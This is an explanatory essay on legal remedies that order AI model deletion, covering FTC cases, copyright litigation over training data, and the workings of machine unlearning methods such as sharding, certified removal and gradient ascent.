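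Even a simply worded order leaves hard cases, and Hutson and Winters ask where to draw the line when a company buys a finished model and then adjusts it. They want regulators to name the models they already know to be affected, and they want independent, publicly funded bodies to trace the data and confirm its deletion. The Everalbum order neither named the affected models nor gave such a body that role.

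### Whether a later repair can cure the violation

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that removing the data's influence from a model is not a defence, mainly in copyright cases, though it may seem less wasteful than destroying the model. They assume, for the sake of argument, that unlearning works perfectly, so that for every input the repaired model gives the same outputs, with the same probabilities, as one retrained without the data. The company is still liable, they argue, because it broke the law when it copied the works. Similarly, a thief who returns stolen property has still committed theft, though the punishment may be lighter.

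The argument assumes that training on copyrighted works without permission is unlawful, which US courts have not settled. The paper cites the June 2025 order in *Bartz v. Anthropic* for its treatment of pirated books, but the judge in that case also held that training on books was fair use. Utsunomiya and colleagues answer that a company can break a contract or a website's terms even where copyright law permits the copying. The Everalbum case is closer to a broken contract than to copyright infringement, since the FTC accused the company of breaking promises to its users.

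Liability alone doesn't justify making a company delete its model, so Utsunomiya and colleagues also rely on what the company gained. It avoided the cost of lawful data and reached the market sooner. They cite a 1990 trade secrets case, *Integrated Cash Management v. Digital Transactions*, in which a court approved an injunction to cancel out a similar head start. A company that has to delete only the source files keeps both advantages, and they warn that a "delete if caught" rule would make misuse a rational strategy.

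This argument works well against deleting only the data, but less well against perfect unlearning. The paper says that what the model learned stays in its weights, but it has already assumed that the model behaves exactly as if the company had never used the data. Such a model would be no more capable than the retrained one. The company would keep the time it saved and its earlier sales, though deleting the model wouldn't take away those sales either. The case for deletion over unlearning is therefore much stronger if unlearning leaves some of the data's benefit in the model.

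Supporters of deletion don't necessarily want a developer to start from nothing. Utsunomiya and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints often, so that a developer can return to a clean one and retrain from there. Chopra also accepted in his speech that a company could sometimes "rewind" a model. Rewinding works best when the company added the data late in development. If the data was in the training set from the beginning, the last clean checkpoint may be almost untrained.

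### Everalbum as a test

Everalbum is a weak example for the deterrence argument. Paravision had released a replacement model four months before the FTC announced the settlement, and Biometric Update described the algorithms Paravision had to delete as "legacy". By the time of the order, the company had probably earned most of what it ever would from the old models, and there was no fine. Another company could conclude that it is safe to train on people's photos for a few years and then switch to lawful data.

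Supporters can reply that replacing the model was itself a penalty, because Paravision had to obtain new images and train again. The law firm Wiley notes in *Facial Recognition Tech and Biometrics Under Scrutiny at FTC* that this remedy may be more burdensome than a payment for many companies. If Paravision replaced its technology because it expected to lose the old models, the threat of deletion had worked before the FTC issued the order. By then, the FTC had already demanded deletion in its Cambridge Analytica order. But Paravision also had commercial reasons for closing the Ever app, and it is unclear how much the prospect of an order influenced its decision to build a new model.

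A law-abiding competitor would also have had to pay much of the replacement cost. Buying images with proper consent is the equivalent of the licence in the example, and Paravision paid for it later. The only extra costs were the repeated work, the disruption and any lost sales. In the example, these would have to exceed 5, half the price of the licence, to make taking the data the worse bet. A developer that had to repeat months of expensive training would easily exceed that threshold, but a company with a small face recognition model might not.

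## The case for narrower remedies

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens of text. If a single 500-word blog post in that text turned out to be unlawful, the FTC's usual wording would require OpenAI to destroy the whole model. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. It applies regardless of how much the post improved the model, whether OpenAI knew about it, or what the model is worth. He accepts that the FTC's own cases were plausibly proportionate, because models such as Everalbum's were specialised tools that depended heavily on the disputed data. He worries about applying the same wording to very large models.

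The term "algorithmic disgorgement" implies a closer link between the wrong and the gain. In ordinary disgorgement, a wrongdoer usually gives up "the net profit attributable to the underlying wrong". *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* gives the example of an employee who embezzles $100,000 and buys a property that rises in value to $150,000. The employer may be able to claim the whole property, because the stolen money paid for all of it. If the employee had instead added $900,000 of honest savings and bought a $1 million building, the employer could normally claim only a tenth of it, whereas a no bad bytes rule would require demolishing the whole building.

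Under restitution law, the claimant has to provide evidence for only a reasonable approximation of the gain, and the profit must not be "unduly remote" from the wrong. Orders that cover any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data don't require even this loose connection.

Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion orders could discourage useful work. A developer that collects billions of web pages can't check the legal status of each one, so the only sure way to avoid the risk of deletion is not to build the model. The threat of deletion could also inflate settlements. Suppose an author who has lost $5,000 has a 1 per cent chance of winning an order to destroy a model worth $1 billion. The developer would rationally pay up to $10 million to settle, nearly all of it unrelated to the author's loss.

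Supporters of deletion can answer that penalties should exceed the gain because regulators miss many violations. Wilf-Townsend partly agrees. If regulators catch one violation in ten, a penalty of ten times the gain restores the deterrent. But no plausible multiple of what one blog post contributed to GPT-4 would equal the model's value.

### Wilf-Townsend's test

Wilf-Townsend proposes that a judge or regulator first estimate roughly how much the model is worth and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If the data accounts for most of the value, deletion is probably appropriate. If it doesn't, the judge should consider how blameworthy the company was and whether deletion would hurt the company much more than keeping the model would hurt the victims. The judge should also ask whether a milder order would be enough.

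Wilf-Townsend argues that deleting Everalbum's face recognition model was a reasonable approximation of taking away what the company had gained. The model was trained mostly on photos from Everalbum's app, with some public datasets added. Any competitor could have downloaded the public photos, so the model's commercial advantage came largely from users' photos.

He still advises regulators to be careful in such a case, because deletion destroys something valuable instead of transferring it. In a private lawsuit, the two sides can bargain. If the model is worth 100 to the company and its destruction is worth 30 to the victims, the company can pay them an amount between the two to give up the order. A regulator can't properly sell a company permission to keep benefiting from a violation, and it doesn't know what price each victim would accept.

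A language model might have 0.01 per cent unlawful text in its training data. In a training set the size of GPT-4's, that is 1.3 billion tokens, or about 11,000 books of average length. The model would probably write code and translate documents almost as well without that text. Deleting the model would therefore be disproportionate to the gain from using the text, so whether to order deletion depends on the other considerations.

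Wilf-Townsend thinks a disproportionate penalty may be justified if the developer knowingly took the books from a pirate site, or kept breaking the same law after repeated warnings. Good faith counts against deletion, as when the developer bought a dataset from a supplier that had vouched for its contents.

To weigh the balance of hardships, he draws on cases about buildings that extend onto a neighbour's land. Courts have usually let the building stand if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder didn't know about the boundary. The neighbour gets money for the strip of land. By analogy, an innocent developer would pay the owners of the 11,000 books and keep the model. By one estimate, training GPT-4 cost $78 million, so retraining a model of that size to remove the books would be a heavy burden.

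The answer could change if the model continues to cause harm. Suppose the 0.01 per cent includes private medical records that users can still extract from the model. If nothing else would stop this, deletion might be right even though the records added almost nothing to the model's value.

Courts usually have alternatives to deletion. A court could order the developer to filter the model's outputs, fine-tune it to withhold certain material, or use machine unlearning. It could also charge the developer a fee whenever the model produces text too close to a protected work, set high enough to encourage the developer to prevent such outputs. Wilf-Townsend admits that these measures are imperfect. Filters miss things, and a court would have to decide whether a passage 80 per cent identical to the original triggers the fee. He concedes that deletion may sometimes be preferable because it is easier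 to administer.

The result also depends on who sues. *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) cited the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI as a case where deletion would probably be disproportionate. The later article allows that deletion might be justified if OpenAI infringed the copyright in huge portions of its training data. One author's claim to a handful of essays may weigh almost nothing against a model that cost millions to train, but the combined claims of every author in the dataset could weigh heavily. Wilf-Townsend therefore suggests handling such claims together, for example in class actions.

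### The difficulty of valuing data

The law professor Margot Kaminski (2025), writing in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, objects that estimating how much value came from the unlawful data could undo some of deletion's main benefits. Regulators turned to deletion partly because they didn't have to put a price on data. Under Wilf-Townsend's test, they would have to argue about that price before they could get an order.

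The argument could be difficult even for the face recognition model. Suppose the model would be worth 60 if the company had trained it only on public photos, 80 if it had used only the app's photos, and 100 with both. Taking away the app's photos lowers the value from 100 to 60, so they seem to have contributed 40. But a company that started with nothing and added the app's photos first would gain 80 from them. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that researchers have applied to training data, averages the contribution over every order in which one could add the datasets:

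(80 + 40) / 2 = 60

The app's photos therefore account for 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the model's value, depending on the method. The company's expert would choose 40 and the regulator's would choose 80. All three figures are valid because the two datasets partly substitute for each other, so their contributions don't simply add up.

These methods also require knowing how the model would perform without the disputed photos. The most reliable way to find out is to retrain it without them, but a company that had done this could switch to the new model. For a large language model, this test would cost about as much as the remedy it was meant to inform.

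Wilf-Townsend replies that a rough estimate is often enough. Suppose the language model trained on 11,000 unlawful books is worth $1 billion. If every token contributes equally, the books account for $100,000 of that. The authors' settlement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came to about $3,000 a book. Using that rate instead gives $33 million, 330 times as much, although the rate reflects Anthropic's legal risk rather than how much the books contributed to its models. By either estimate, more than 96 per cent of the model's value came from elsewhere, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which method is used.

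Kaminski's objection is more serious for cases in between. A company might fine-tune a general language model on a small set of unlawfully obtained medical conversations. Those conversations could be a tiny fraction of the training data and still be the reason hospitals buy the product. Wilf-Townsend accepts that such questions need care, but points out that courts already handle hard valuations in ordinary disgorgement.

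The rules for disgorgement also suggest a way to reduce the burden on regulators. Under the Restatement of Restitution, an influential summary of US law, once the claimant has reasonably approximated the wrongdoer's gain, the wrongdoer bears the risk of any remaining uncertainty. A court could likewise require a company to show that most of a model's value came from lawful data. The company can prove this more easily than a regulator can, and it would bear the consequences if it had kept poor records.

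### Harm from making a model and harm from using it

Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* distinguishes two kinds of disgorgement by their purpose. Data-based disgorgement targets a model because of how a company obtained the training data, while use-based disgorgement targets a model because its use harms people. Both end with the model being deleted, but they have different justifications and should therefore have different limits.

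Data-based disgorgement follows the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Lee compares it with the "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule in US criminal trials, which bars prosecutors from using evidence from an illegal search or further evidence it led to. Chopra's remark about the fruits of Everalbum's deception echoes this phrase. But prosecutors may use the evidence if the police also found it through an independent source or would inevitably have found it. The FTC's orders have no equivalent exceptions, so a developer can't keep its model by proving that it would have built nearly the same one without the disputed data.

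Use-based disgorgement is closer to a product recall, which doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer broke the law. Recalls in the United States covered about 67 million Takata airbags because some ruptured and injured or killed people, and they started before regulators knew why the airbags were rupturing. Regulators need a pattern of failures in normal use. One accident is usually not enough, since almost any product will occasionally hurt someone.

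Recalls also vary in severity. A manufacturer may only have to add a warning or make a small repair. It has to stop sales and offer refunds only if milder steps won't work. Peloton recalled a treadmill after a child's death and more than 70 other incidents, then resumed selling it about two years later with a new rear guard. The equivalent of a model deletion order would have required Peloton to destroy the design.

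Rite Aid's facial recognition system would have suited this graduated approach. A regulator could first have required better photos and proper staff training, then corrections to the model, and finally a suspension if innocent shoppers were still being stopped. The five-year ban and testing requirements in the actual order work in much the same way. However, Lee regards the order's deletion clause as data-based.

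The comparison is much less helpful for a case like Everalbum's. A warning label or a repair makes a product safer, but it doesn't take away what a company gained by deceiving its users. A narrower remedy there would require a way to measure or remove that gain, which brings back the problem of valuation. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss alternatives including injunctions, fine-tuning, unlearning and training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular data influenced a model.

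### Costs to innocent users

Lee also argues that the company that deletes a model may not be the one that did wrong or the one that suffers most. She describes a shop whose security camera sends video to one company's service, which detects faces and passes them to another company's service for identification. Each service may use a model that someone else built. Many businesses that have never heard of each other can depend on the same model in the cloud, and they all lose it if its owner has to take it offline.

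Suppose a data broker unlawfully collects health records and sells them to a developer. The developer trains a model, and 200 hospitals build their own software on it. An order to destroy the model would hurt the developer and all 200 hospitals, while the broker would keep the money. According to Kaminski's review, Lee would still accept deletion if the offence was egregious or the potential harm very great, but expects that many cases won't meet either condition.

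This is a good reason to consider third parties, but it doesn't justify exempting every model that many people use. Such an exemption would reward developers for signing up customers quickly, because each new customer would make deletion less likely. Customers can also protect themselves to some extent by asking where a model's data came from and negotiating contracts that compensate them if they lose the model. A court could reduce the harm by giving them time to find a replacement. If the concern is that the broker escapes punishment, the regulator can pursue the broker too, as South Korea's commission did when it fined Kakao Pay for supplying the data behind Alipay's model.

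### The FTC's legal authority

In April 2021 the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to take away unlawful profits. The agency had won a $1.27 billion order against a payday lending business under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to ask a court for a permanent injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the justices unanimously held that this section doesn't let courts order defendants to repay money. They reasoned that injunctions under section 13(b) address ongoing or future violations, because the text refers to a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law.

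If model deletion were disgorgement, this ruling might have ended its use under section 13(b). Wilf-Townsend argues that the remedy survives because it takes no money and prevents future use of the model. The misleading name would then be harmless, because the order's effect is what matters.

The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with the usual justification for deletion. Chopra and Slaughter defended the remedy as a way to strip companies of what they had gained, which sounds like a remedy for past conduct. Suppose a company stopped taking users' photos a year ago, has since told them the truth, and still sells the model. To get an injunction under section 13(b), the FTC would have to persuade a judge that selling the model continues the violation or that another violation is coming. That would be easier if the model still revealed people's photos than if the photos had only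 made it more accurate.

The orders against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum avoid this difficulty because the FTC issued them through its own administrative process, which rests on a different part of the Act. The Ring and Rite Aid orders, however, came from federal courts in cases where the agency had sought a permanent injunction.

Kaminski thinks the FTC's commissioners may have been trying to replace the monetary remedies they were losing. The timing only partly supports this. The agency ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete its algorithms in 2019 and announced the Everalbum settlement three months before the ruling, but it ordered deletion more often afterwards.

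An order must also be specific enough to obey. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonable" data security programme. The court objected that the order didn't prohibit any particular act or set a clear standard, so a judge couldn't fairly decide whether LabMD had complied.

Narrower remedies are more exposed than deletion orders to the objection raised in LabMD, that an FTC order was too vague to enforce. An order to destroy every model trained on certain photos is much more specific than one to reduce a model's reliance on them "as far as reasonable", despite doubts about whether it covers distilled models and what Ring could call "technically infeasible". To make the narrower order specific enough, the FTC would have to name a test and a passing score, which requires more technical knowledge than ordering the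 company to delete a file.

No company has forced the FTC to defend model deletion in court, because Cambridge Analytica didn't oppose its order and the other companies settled. Judges signed some of the settlements, but neither side asked them to reject the deletion clause. Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025 that no court had yet ruled on model deletion, and no contested judgment on such an FTC order appears to have followed.

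Other litigants haven't obtained such a judgment either. In 2022 Texas sued Meta for running face recognition on Texans' photos without consent and asked the court to order Meta to destroy any neural network improved with them. The case settled in 2024 without that term. A mother who blamed the chatbot company Character.AI for her son's suicide also requested deletion, arguing that the company had trained its models on his data and that its chatbot was dangerous. The FTC is now reluctant to seek the remedy, so the first real test may well come from a private lawsuit.

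### Copyright law's power of destruction

Section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Part V*, lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies at the end of a case, so copyright owners don't have to rely on a general power to grant injunctions. The section also covers printing plates, moulds and "other articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced".

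If a model's weights contain a memorised book, a copyright owner can argue that section 503(b) covers the model both as an infringing copy and as something like a printing plate, because someone can use it to produce more copies. Both arguments are much stronger for Llama 3.1 70B, from which researchers extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter book, than for a model that learned only grammar from the same text. Whether section 503(b) covers a model therefore depends on what the model can reproduce, whereas the FTC's definition does not depend on this.

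When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, it relied on this section to ask the court to destroy the GPT models and any other language models and training sets that contain its articles. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, whom Wilf-Townsend quotes, counted 16 copyright complaints against generative AI companies in early 2024, four of which explicitly asked courts to destroy models.

None of the main rulings has led to such an order. A court can't order destruction under section 503(b) until it finds infringement, so the cases have focused on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) compares three decisions from 2025 and concludes that they don't point in a single direction.

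In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training language models on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, though for different reasons. *Training on Trial* (2026) explains that Chhabria didn't treat the pirated source of the books as decisive and took seriously the theory that AI-generated works could flood the market and reduce sales of human-written ones. Authors with better evidence of such losses might therefore win.

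A copyright owner won against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of court cases from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court confirmed in September 2026 that this was not fair use. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. ROSS had also closed years earlier, so destroying its model would have made little practical difference.

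The ruling in *Bartz* left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. WBHM's *In a first-of-its-kind decision, an AI company wins a copyright infringement lawsuit* quotes Mary Rasenberger, head of the Authors Guild, calling the decision's effect on authors "actually quite good" because the judge had recognised the piracy. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, and about half a million books were at issue, so the theoretical maximum was around $75 billion. Copyright damages can evidently threaten a developer about as much as a deletion order can, so replacing deletion with damages doesn't guarantee a proportionate result.

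Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement required the company to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, but not its models. This followed from Alsup's finding that the library was unlawful but the training was not. NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian law school blog, objects that destroying source files doesn't necessarily remove their influence from a model. That is true, but it is a reason to destroy the model only if the training itself was unlawful.

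The *Times* could still obtain a different result. Its case was pending in November 2026 along with other suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. If the *Times* proves infringement, the court "may" order destruction under section 503(b), but it doesn't have to. Wilf-Townsend expects judges to apply the four-part test for permanent injunctions from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). The *Times* would have to show that it has suffered irreparable harm, money can't compensate it, the balance of hardships favours it, and an injunction would serve the public interest.

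Courts once presumed irreparable harm when they found copyright infringement. According to Samuelson, this changed after an influential 2010 appeals court decision required copyright owners to prove all four parts of the test for an injunction. Courts have since refused injunctions more often, including where the owner's evidence of irreparable harm was weak or the public would be better off without the order.

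OpenAI could argue that destroying the GPT models would harm the public interest, because many people and businesses use them. The Department of Justice (2026) told the court in September that the United States has a strong interest in whether training on written works is fair use, citing the need to "retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". A judge deciding whether to order the models destroyed would probably hear the same concern. OpenAI could also argue that money is an adequate remedy, because the *Times* agreed in 2025 to license its articles to Amazon for AI training.

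## The case for unlearning, and how the methods work

A judge who thought damages too weak and destruction too harsh could let OpenAI keep its models on the condition that it remove whatever the *Times* articles had contributed to them. OpenAI would no longer benefit from the newspaper's work, and the businesses that depend on the models could keep using them.

In *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), Achille, Kearns and two colleagues surveyed ways to do this. All four worked for Amazon Web Services, and Amazon has an interest in alternatives to deletion because it develops large models itself. They borrowed the FTC's word "disgorgement" but used it to mean removing the effects of improperly used data, preferably without training a new model from scratch.

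They addressed developers and didn't propose that regulators order unlearning. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad did propose this in *Forget Me Not?* (2026). They want regulators to match the remedy to the harm, ordering targeted unlearning for some violations and destruction of the model for more serious ones. Jevan Hutson had earlier argued, with Winters, that companies should lose their models, and the new article is only a partial retreat from that position. It treats unlearning as one measure among several and warns against accepting an incomplete technical fix in place of real accountability.

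Retraining the model without the disputed data would satisfy most critics, but Achille and colleagues point out that it is costly and can disrupt customers. Even two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently enough to break software built on them. A hospital that had tested its software with the old model would have to retest it with the new one.

### What counts as removing the influence

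Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, proposed that after a company deletes a person's data, its systems should be in the same or nearly the same state as if that person had never supplied any. This standard goes further than the GDPR, which says that withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful and so seems to let a company keep the results. It also requires a company to track how it uses each person's data. In its basic form, it forbids passing the data to anyone else, because the company then couldn't be sure it was deleted everywhere. Garg and colleagues assume the company is honest, since a dishonest one could keep a secret copy.

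Unlearning researchers try to remove the influence of certain training data, which they call the forget set, from a model. They judge the result against the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without that data.

Achille and colleagues divide the methods into structural and empirical. A structural method organises training so that the developer knows which parts of a model the data affected. An empirical method limits or reverses the data's effect without isolating it within the model, so the developer must calculate or test how much remains. The later journal version, *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024), renames the empirical methods "behavioral" but keeps the distinction.

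| Method | Type | Preparation before training | Why the influence should be gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Structural | None | The new model never used the data |
| Splitting the data among separate sub-models | Structural | Required | The developer retrains or drops every sub-model that used the data |
| Differential privacy | Empirical | Required | A proof limits the effect of any one record |
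| Adjusting the weights afterwards | Empirical | Helpful, sometimes required | A proof for simple models, tests for complex ones |

A regulator would find it much easier to write an order around a structural method, because the order could name the parts of the model the company must delete. An order to use an empirical method would be more open to the objection in *LabMD* that the order was too vague to enforce.

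### Exact unlearning by sharding

Exact unlearning produces any given model with the same probability as retraining without the forget set. It doesn't have to produce the same weights, since two retraining runs would also differ. Bourtoule and colleagues achieve it with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated).

The developer splits the training data into parts, called shards, and puts each record in only one of them. It trains one sub-model on each shard and passes no information between the sub-models. To classify a new photo, it runs every sub-model and takes a majority vote or averages their answers. If someone withdraws a record, the developer removes it from the shard that contained it and retrains that shard's sub-model. The other sub-models never used the record, so they can stay as they are.

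Suppose a company splits a million photos into 20 shards of 50,000. Removing one photo means retraining on the other 49,999 in its shard, about a twentieth of the work of full retraining.

The saving disappears quickly as more people withdraw. If 100 of the photos are scattered at random, each one has a 19 in 20 chance of missing any given shard. The average number of shards that all 100 miss is:

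20 × (19/20)^100 ≈ 0.12

The company would have to retrain every sub-model nearly nine times out of ten. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of records, assuming the company handles them all at once.

| Records withdrawn | Shards untouched, on average | Share of the data to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5% |
| 10 | 12 | 40% |
| 60 | 0.9 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 99.4% |

Handling the 100 requests one at a time would take much more work, because the company would retrain a twentieth of the model 100 times, which is equivalent to five full trainings.

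Slicing further reduces the retraining needed for a single request, by at most a third on average. The developer divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one by one, and saves a checkpoint before each addition. If the withdrawn record was in the last slice, the developer can return to the latest checkpoint and redo only the final stage, but if it was in the first slice, the developer has to retrain on the whole shard.

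Bourtoule and colleagues ran experiments with 20 shards of 50 slices each. Removing 8 records from a dataset of shopping habits was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and removing 18 records from a dataset of house numbers was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. The results were much worse on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos in 1,000 categories. Removing 39 records was only 1.36 times faster. Top-five accuracy, the share of photos for which the right category was among the model's top five guesses, fell by more than 19 points because each sub-model had too few examples of each category to learn from.

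Starting from a model already trained on public data largely solves the accuracy problem. With this approach and ten shards, top-five accuracy on another image dataset fell by less than one percentage point. But the company can't easily remove the influence of data used to train the starting model.

### Sharding and deletion orders

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA to handle requests from people who want a company to erase their data. They cite Google figures suggesting that such requests affect roughly one record in a million. At that rate, the company with a million photos would have to remove one, the case where sharding helps most.

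Model deletion orders cover whole collections of data. The Kurbo case involved at least several hundred children, and the Everalbum order covered the biometric data of everyone who had used the Ever app. With that much data spread randomly across shards, sharding would have saved almost no retraining.

Sharding would have worked well for Everalbum if the company had kept its users' photos and the public datasets in separate shards. It could then have deleted the sub-models trained on users' photos and kept the others, without retraining anything. Even on a literal reading of the order, the remaining sub-models would probably have been lawful, because Everalbum would have developed them without its users' data. Achille and colleagues give the similar example of an expiring data licence. If the licensed data has its own shard, the developer can drop that shard on the expiry date.

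A company has to choose its shards before it knows what a regulator will object to. The Ring order depended on whether customers had recorded a video before March 2018, and the Edmodo order on whether a parent or school had given permission. Splitting data by source would have helped in either case only if the company had also recorded those facts and separated the data by them. Achille and colleagues also warn that a sub-model trained on a single source may fit that kind of data too closely, and that combining several such models can give much worse results than training one model on all the data.

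A company may still be able to guess which data it is most likely to have to delete. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a version that groups records by how likely their owners are to withdraw them, using invented withdrawal rates for three countries. It reduced the expected retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7 to 94.4 per cent. They caution that this could make a model less fair, because people whom a model treats badly may be more likely to withdraw their data, which would then be grouped in small shards. For deletion orders, the obvious candidates for separate shards are data about children and data whose consent records are incomplete.

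### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning allows a small difference from the retrained reference but proves a limit on it. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define the limit with two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). Let T be any set of models that training could produce. A method is certified if, for every T:

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained reference is in T) + δ

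P(retrained reference is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in T) + δ

P means probability, and e is about 2.718. If ε and δ are both zero, the probabilities are equal and the unlearning is exact. A larger ε allows the probabilities to differ by a larger factor, and δ allows a small extra difference.

Suppose an investigator examines a model to find out whether it was ever trained on a certain person's record. T is the set of models for which the investigator would answer yes. If the investigator wrongly answers yes for 5 per cent of models that never used the record, and δ is negligible, then with ε = 0.1 the investigator can correctly answer yes for at most about 5.5 per cent of models that unlearned it, which is little better than guessing. With ε = 1, the value in most of Guo and colleagues' experiments, the limit is 13.6 per cent.

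An unlearned model can reveal a deleted record even if its weights are close to those of the retrained reference. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which each weight depends on only one record. Retraining without a given record would set its weight to zero. If unlearning leaves the weight at 0.001, the two models are nearly identical, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the record was in the training data.

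### A Newton step and noise

Guo and colleagues' method suits models whose loss has the shape of a smooth bowl, with a single lowest point where training ends. Taking away a record changes the bowl slightly and moves its lowest point. A Newton step estimates the new lowest point from the slope and curvature at the old one:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ

Δ is the gradient of the withdrawn record's loss at the old weights, which measures how strongly the record was pulling on them. H is the curvature of the loss on the remaining data, and multiplying Δ by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts that pull into how far to move the weights.

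The average of ten numbers is a model of this kind if the loss for each number is half its squared distance from the weight. The weight is 10, so the gradient for the withdrawn 45 is 10 − 45 = −35. Each of the nine remaining numbers adds 1 to the curvature, which makes it 9. The Newton step gives:

10 + (−35)/9 = 55/9

The step gives exactly the average of the other nine numbers because the loss is a parabola. For most other models, including logistic regression (a standard method for sorting things into two classes), the loss's curvature changes along the way, so the result is slightly off.

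The remaining error could reveal something about the withdrawn record, so Guo and colleagues hide it with noise. They add a random term to the loss during the original training, which shifts its lowest point by an amount an outsider can't predict. If the noise is large enough compared with the error, the two inequalities hold. Each removal adds to the possible error, and once the total exceeds a limit fixed in advance, the developer has to retrain.

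In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to recognise types of scene in a million photos. Preparing it for more than 10,000 removals lowered its accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. Each removal took about half a second, compared with about two minutes for retraining. But the method applied only to the model's last layer. The rest came from a network trained on a billion Instagram images, which they treated as public data that nobody would ask to remove. In a dispute over unlawfully collected photos, those images might be the data at issue.

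### Why the proof doesn't extend to large networks

A large neural network doesn't meet the assumptions behind the proof. Its loss has many low points instead of one, and the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one training reaches. Without the withdrawn record, training might have ended at a different low point, and the developer can't work out which one from the slope and curvature at the old weights. Guo and colleagues describe such models as "unsupported".

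The size of H is also a problem. H has one row and one column for each weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it would have 64 billion billion entries. Researchers can approximate H, but then they also have to prove a limit on the approximation error.

The proof is also weaker for many records than for a single one. In Guo and colleagues' worst case, the limit on the error from removing 100 records in one step is about 10,000 times the limit for one record. Removing them one at a time reduces this to 100 times. The developer must have added the noise before the first request, so a regulator can't order a company to apply the method to an existing model trained without it.

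Later work has extended the theory, mostly for simple models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that a second Newton step helps greatly in logistic regression with very many weights. When the model becomes 100 times larger, the error after one step falls by a factor of about 10, and the error after two steps by about 1,000. But *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods as "poorly understood", because most of the theory still covers models with few weights and bowl-shaped losses.

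Differential privacy avoids the need for a removal step. The developer adds noise throughout training so that no single record can have more than a small effect, and the same two inequalities then hold for any one record. Deletion orders are again a difficulty because they cover many records. If ε is 0.1 for one record, it can be as high as 10 for a group of 100, which allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000 and makes the guarantee worthless. The noise can also ruin a model's accuracy. When Guo and colleagues trained a whole network this way to read house numbers, with ε at about 0.1, it was only 22.7 per cent accurate.

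Achille and colleagues also suggest training on a synthetic imitation instead of the original data. A flower classifier trained on imitation photos was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for one trained on the real photos. Even if the method worked better, it might not satisfy a regulator, because a company that imitates unlawfully collected photos is still using what it learned from them. The Rite Aid order's phrase "derived in whole or in part" would probably cover the resulting model.

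### Approximate unlearning in language models

For a large language model that already exists, the remaining option is approximate unlearning, which changes the weights without any proof that the unlearning worked. Its great advantage is that it takes far less computing time than training. Hutson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a language model unlearn the Harry Potter books. Training the model had taken 184,000 hours of graphics processor time, and the unlearning took about one hour.

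The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards. The developer takes the forget set and shifts each weight in the direction that raises the loss:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × gradient

Gradient ascent makes the model less likely with each step to produce the text in the forget set. But the loss has no upper limit, so the method has no built-in stopping point, and too many steps can leave the model unable to write normal sentences. A variant called GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set, a sample of data the developer wants to keep.

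Negative preference optimization, or NPO, slows down as it proceeds. It comes from preference training, in which developers show a model a better and a worse answer and adjust the weights to favour the better one. NPO treats the forget set as a collection of worse answers and supplies no better ones. Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives a passage, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. In the simplest version of NPO, the strength of each step compared with gradient ascent is:

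2r / (1 + r)

At the start, *r* is 1 and the two methods make equally strong updates. When the passage has become ten times less likely, *r* is 0.1 and NPO's update is only about 18 per cent as strong as gradient ascent's, so NPO is much less likely to wreck the model. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) compares a new method with three standard ones: gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO.

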